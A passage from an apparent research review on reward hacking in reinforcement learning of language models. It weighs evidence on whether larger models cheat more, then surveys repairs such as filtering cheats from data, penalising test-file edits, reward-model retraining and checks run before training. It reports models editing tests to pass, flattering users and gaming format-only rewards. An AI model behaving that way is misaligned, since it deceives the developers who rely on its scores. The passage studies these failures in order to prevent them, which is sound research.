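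But a stronger model also knows more honest solutions. Suppose a weak model solves a problem honestly once in 1,000 attempts and cheats once in 10,000. About 9% of its successes are cheats. Suppose a stronger model solves the same problem honestly half the time and cheats once in 100 attempts. It cheats 100 times as often as the weak model, but only about 2% of its successes are cheats. The danger is then greatest on tasks just beyond what the model can solve honestly. Knowledge protects against sycophancy in a similar way. If a model is sure of the facts whatever the user believes, p(1 − p) in Shapira and colleagues' formula is close to zero, and there is almost no amplification.

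Evidence on whether larger models exploit rewards more is mixed. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which sycophancy tended to rise with scale, and Luo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which more capable agents exploited misspecified rewards more effectively. But Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence for policies of two sizes. In *Countdown-Code*, the models that cheated most after fine-tuning on data containing 1.2% cheats were among the larger ones, but another of similar size never cheated, and a model with 3 billion parameters had learned to cheat without any examples. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the differences to a mixture of size, architecture and training data.

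*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images. Across several reward designs and model sizes, gains in proxy reward went disproportionately to responses that hacked the reward. In one chart-reading task that rewarded only the format of the answer, the reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. Hacking persisted as models grew, at least up to 32 billion parameters, but this is weaker evidence than a rising trend would be.

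The evidence for stronger search is therefore much better than the evidence for size. Testing the second version of the claim would require holding the optimizer fixed and varying only the reference policy's knowledge, and few experiments do this.

### Repairing the data and the reward

Since pessimism accepts the proxy's ranking of familiar behaviour, the remaining options are to change which behaviour is familiar or to correct the ranking.

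One defence is to remove exploits from the reference data. Khalifa and colleagues deleted the cheats from their fine-tuning examples and repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, the best result of any method they tried. Filtering gives the data something like the positive bias that can protect offline agents. It also makes a KL penalty more useful. If filtering reduces the reference model's rate of cheating from 1.2% to one in a million, the KL divergence of a policy that always cheats rises from 4.4 nats to 13.8.

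The filter worked because the researchers could check every example against the true goal, whereas the usual filter keeps any example that passes the test. They had to check the examples only once, before training. Filtering can't guarantee that a model won't discover an exploit for itself, and two of the eight models did. For those cases, a program can detect edits to the test files and penalise them during training. This kept cheating below 20% while honest performance continued to improve. Telling the model not to modify the tests also reduced cheating, but the stricter of two such instructions drove honest performance to zero.

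Retraining the reward model on the policy's current outputs corrects errors that come from scarce data. It helps less with raters' mistakes, because the same raters will probably repeat them. Retraining is also resource-intensive, so *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lighter substitute called R2M. It feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and updates only a small part of that model after each training step. This raised win rates on a chat benchmark by 5 to 8 points. But R2M uses no new human labels. It pairs the responses that the reward model itself scores highest and lowest, and trains on the highest as the better one. In the supplement example, it would label the confident reply as better and reinforce the error. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other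 can end up with the same blind spots.

A developer who can correct only some of a proxy's errors should probably start with those at the top of the ranking. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how different errors affect a KL-penalized policy when true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the proxy ranks the best 10% of responses correctly and reverses the order of the rest. At a KL divergence of 1.3 nats, the average true reward is 0.64, compared with 0.90 for a perfect proxy. At 2.9 nats, the figures are 0.97 and 0.98. If the proxy instead reverses only the top 10%, strong optimization converges on responses at the 90th percentile of true reward.

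The reference policy rarely produces responses good enough for the top of the ranking, so Zhang and colleagues take examples from stronger models. To keep the reward from depending on those models' style, they have a language model write explicit criteria for each prompt, then refine them by asking what distinguishes two excellent responses. On health questions, the policy trained with the refined criteria won 34.4% of comparisons against a stronger model, up from 21.7% with the initial criteria. The same language model wrote the criteria and judged the comparisons, but the score on HealthBench, which uses criteria from experts, also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35.

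The calculation assumes that the proxy score depends only on the true reward, so that two equally good responses always get the same score. Flattery breaks this assumption because it raises a response's score without making the response better. The advice to concentrate on high-scoring responses still seems sound, provided that someone checks them for exploits as well as for small differences in quality.

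Luo and colleagues propose checking for such exploits by running the initial policy before training, labelling its outcomes, and comparing the average proxy reward of each known kind of failure with that of the outcomes it could replace. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and correctly predicted whether the failure would spread in all nine of their studies. Seven of those predictions were made before training. They also repaired the reward by putting every object that the instruction had not named back in its original place after each simulated attempt, then having Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing, and the wrong-drawer rate stayed near its original level.

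Developers can repair a reward for language models too, if they have examples of the hack. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) infers what a model's training rewarded from how the model's behaviour changed. It then breaks that reward into interpretable features and penalizes the ones that are unusually strong in known hacks. In a test with a gold reward model, the gap between proxy and gold reward was 1.86 after ordinary training, 1.42 with a KL penalty and 0.41 with this method. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hack, so it can't help with an exploit that nobody has noticed.

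Finding an unnoticed exploit requires a check that does not share the proxy's weaknesses, such as the simulator's record of the drawers or the arithmetic in *Countdown-Code*. Developers often check open-ended answers by reading a sample themselves. The judges in the study by Wen and colleagues did much the same, and they approved more wrong answers after the model's training than before. A useful check has to draw on something the original raters lacked, such as more time, the source documents or a much larger set of tests.
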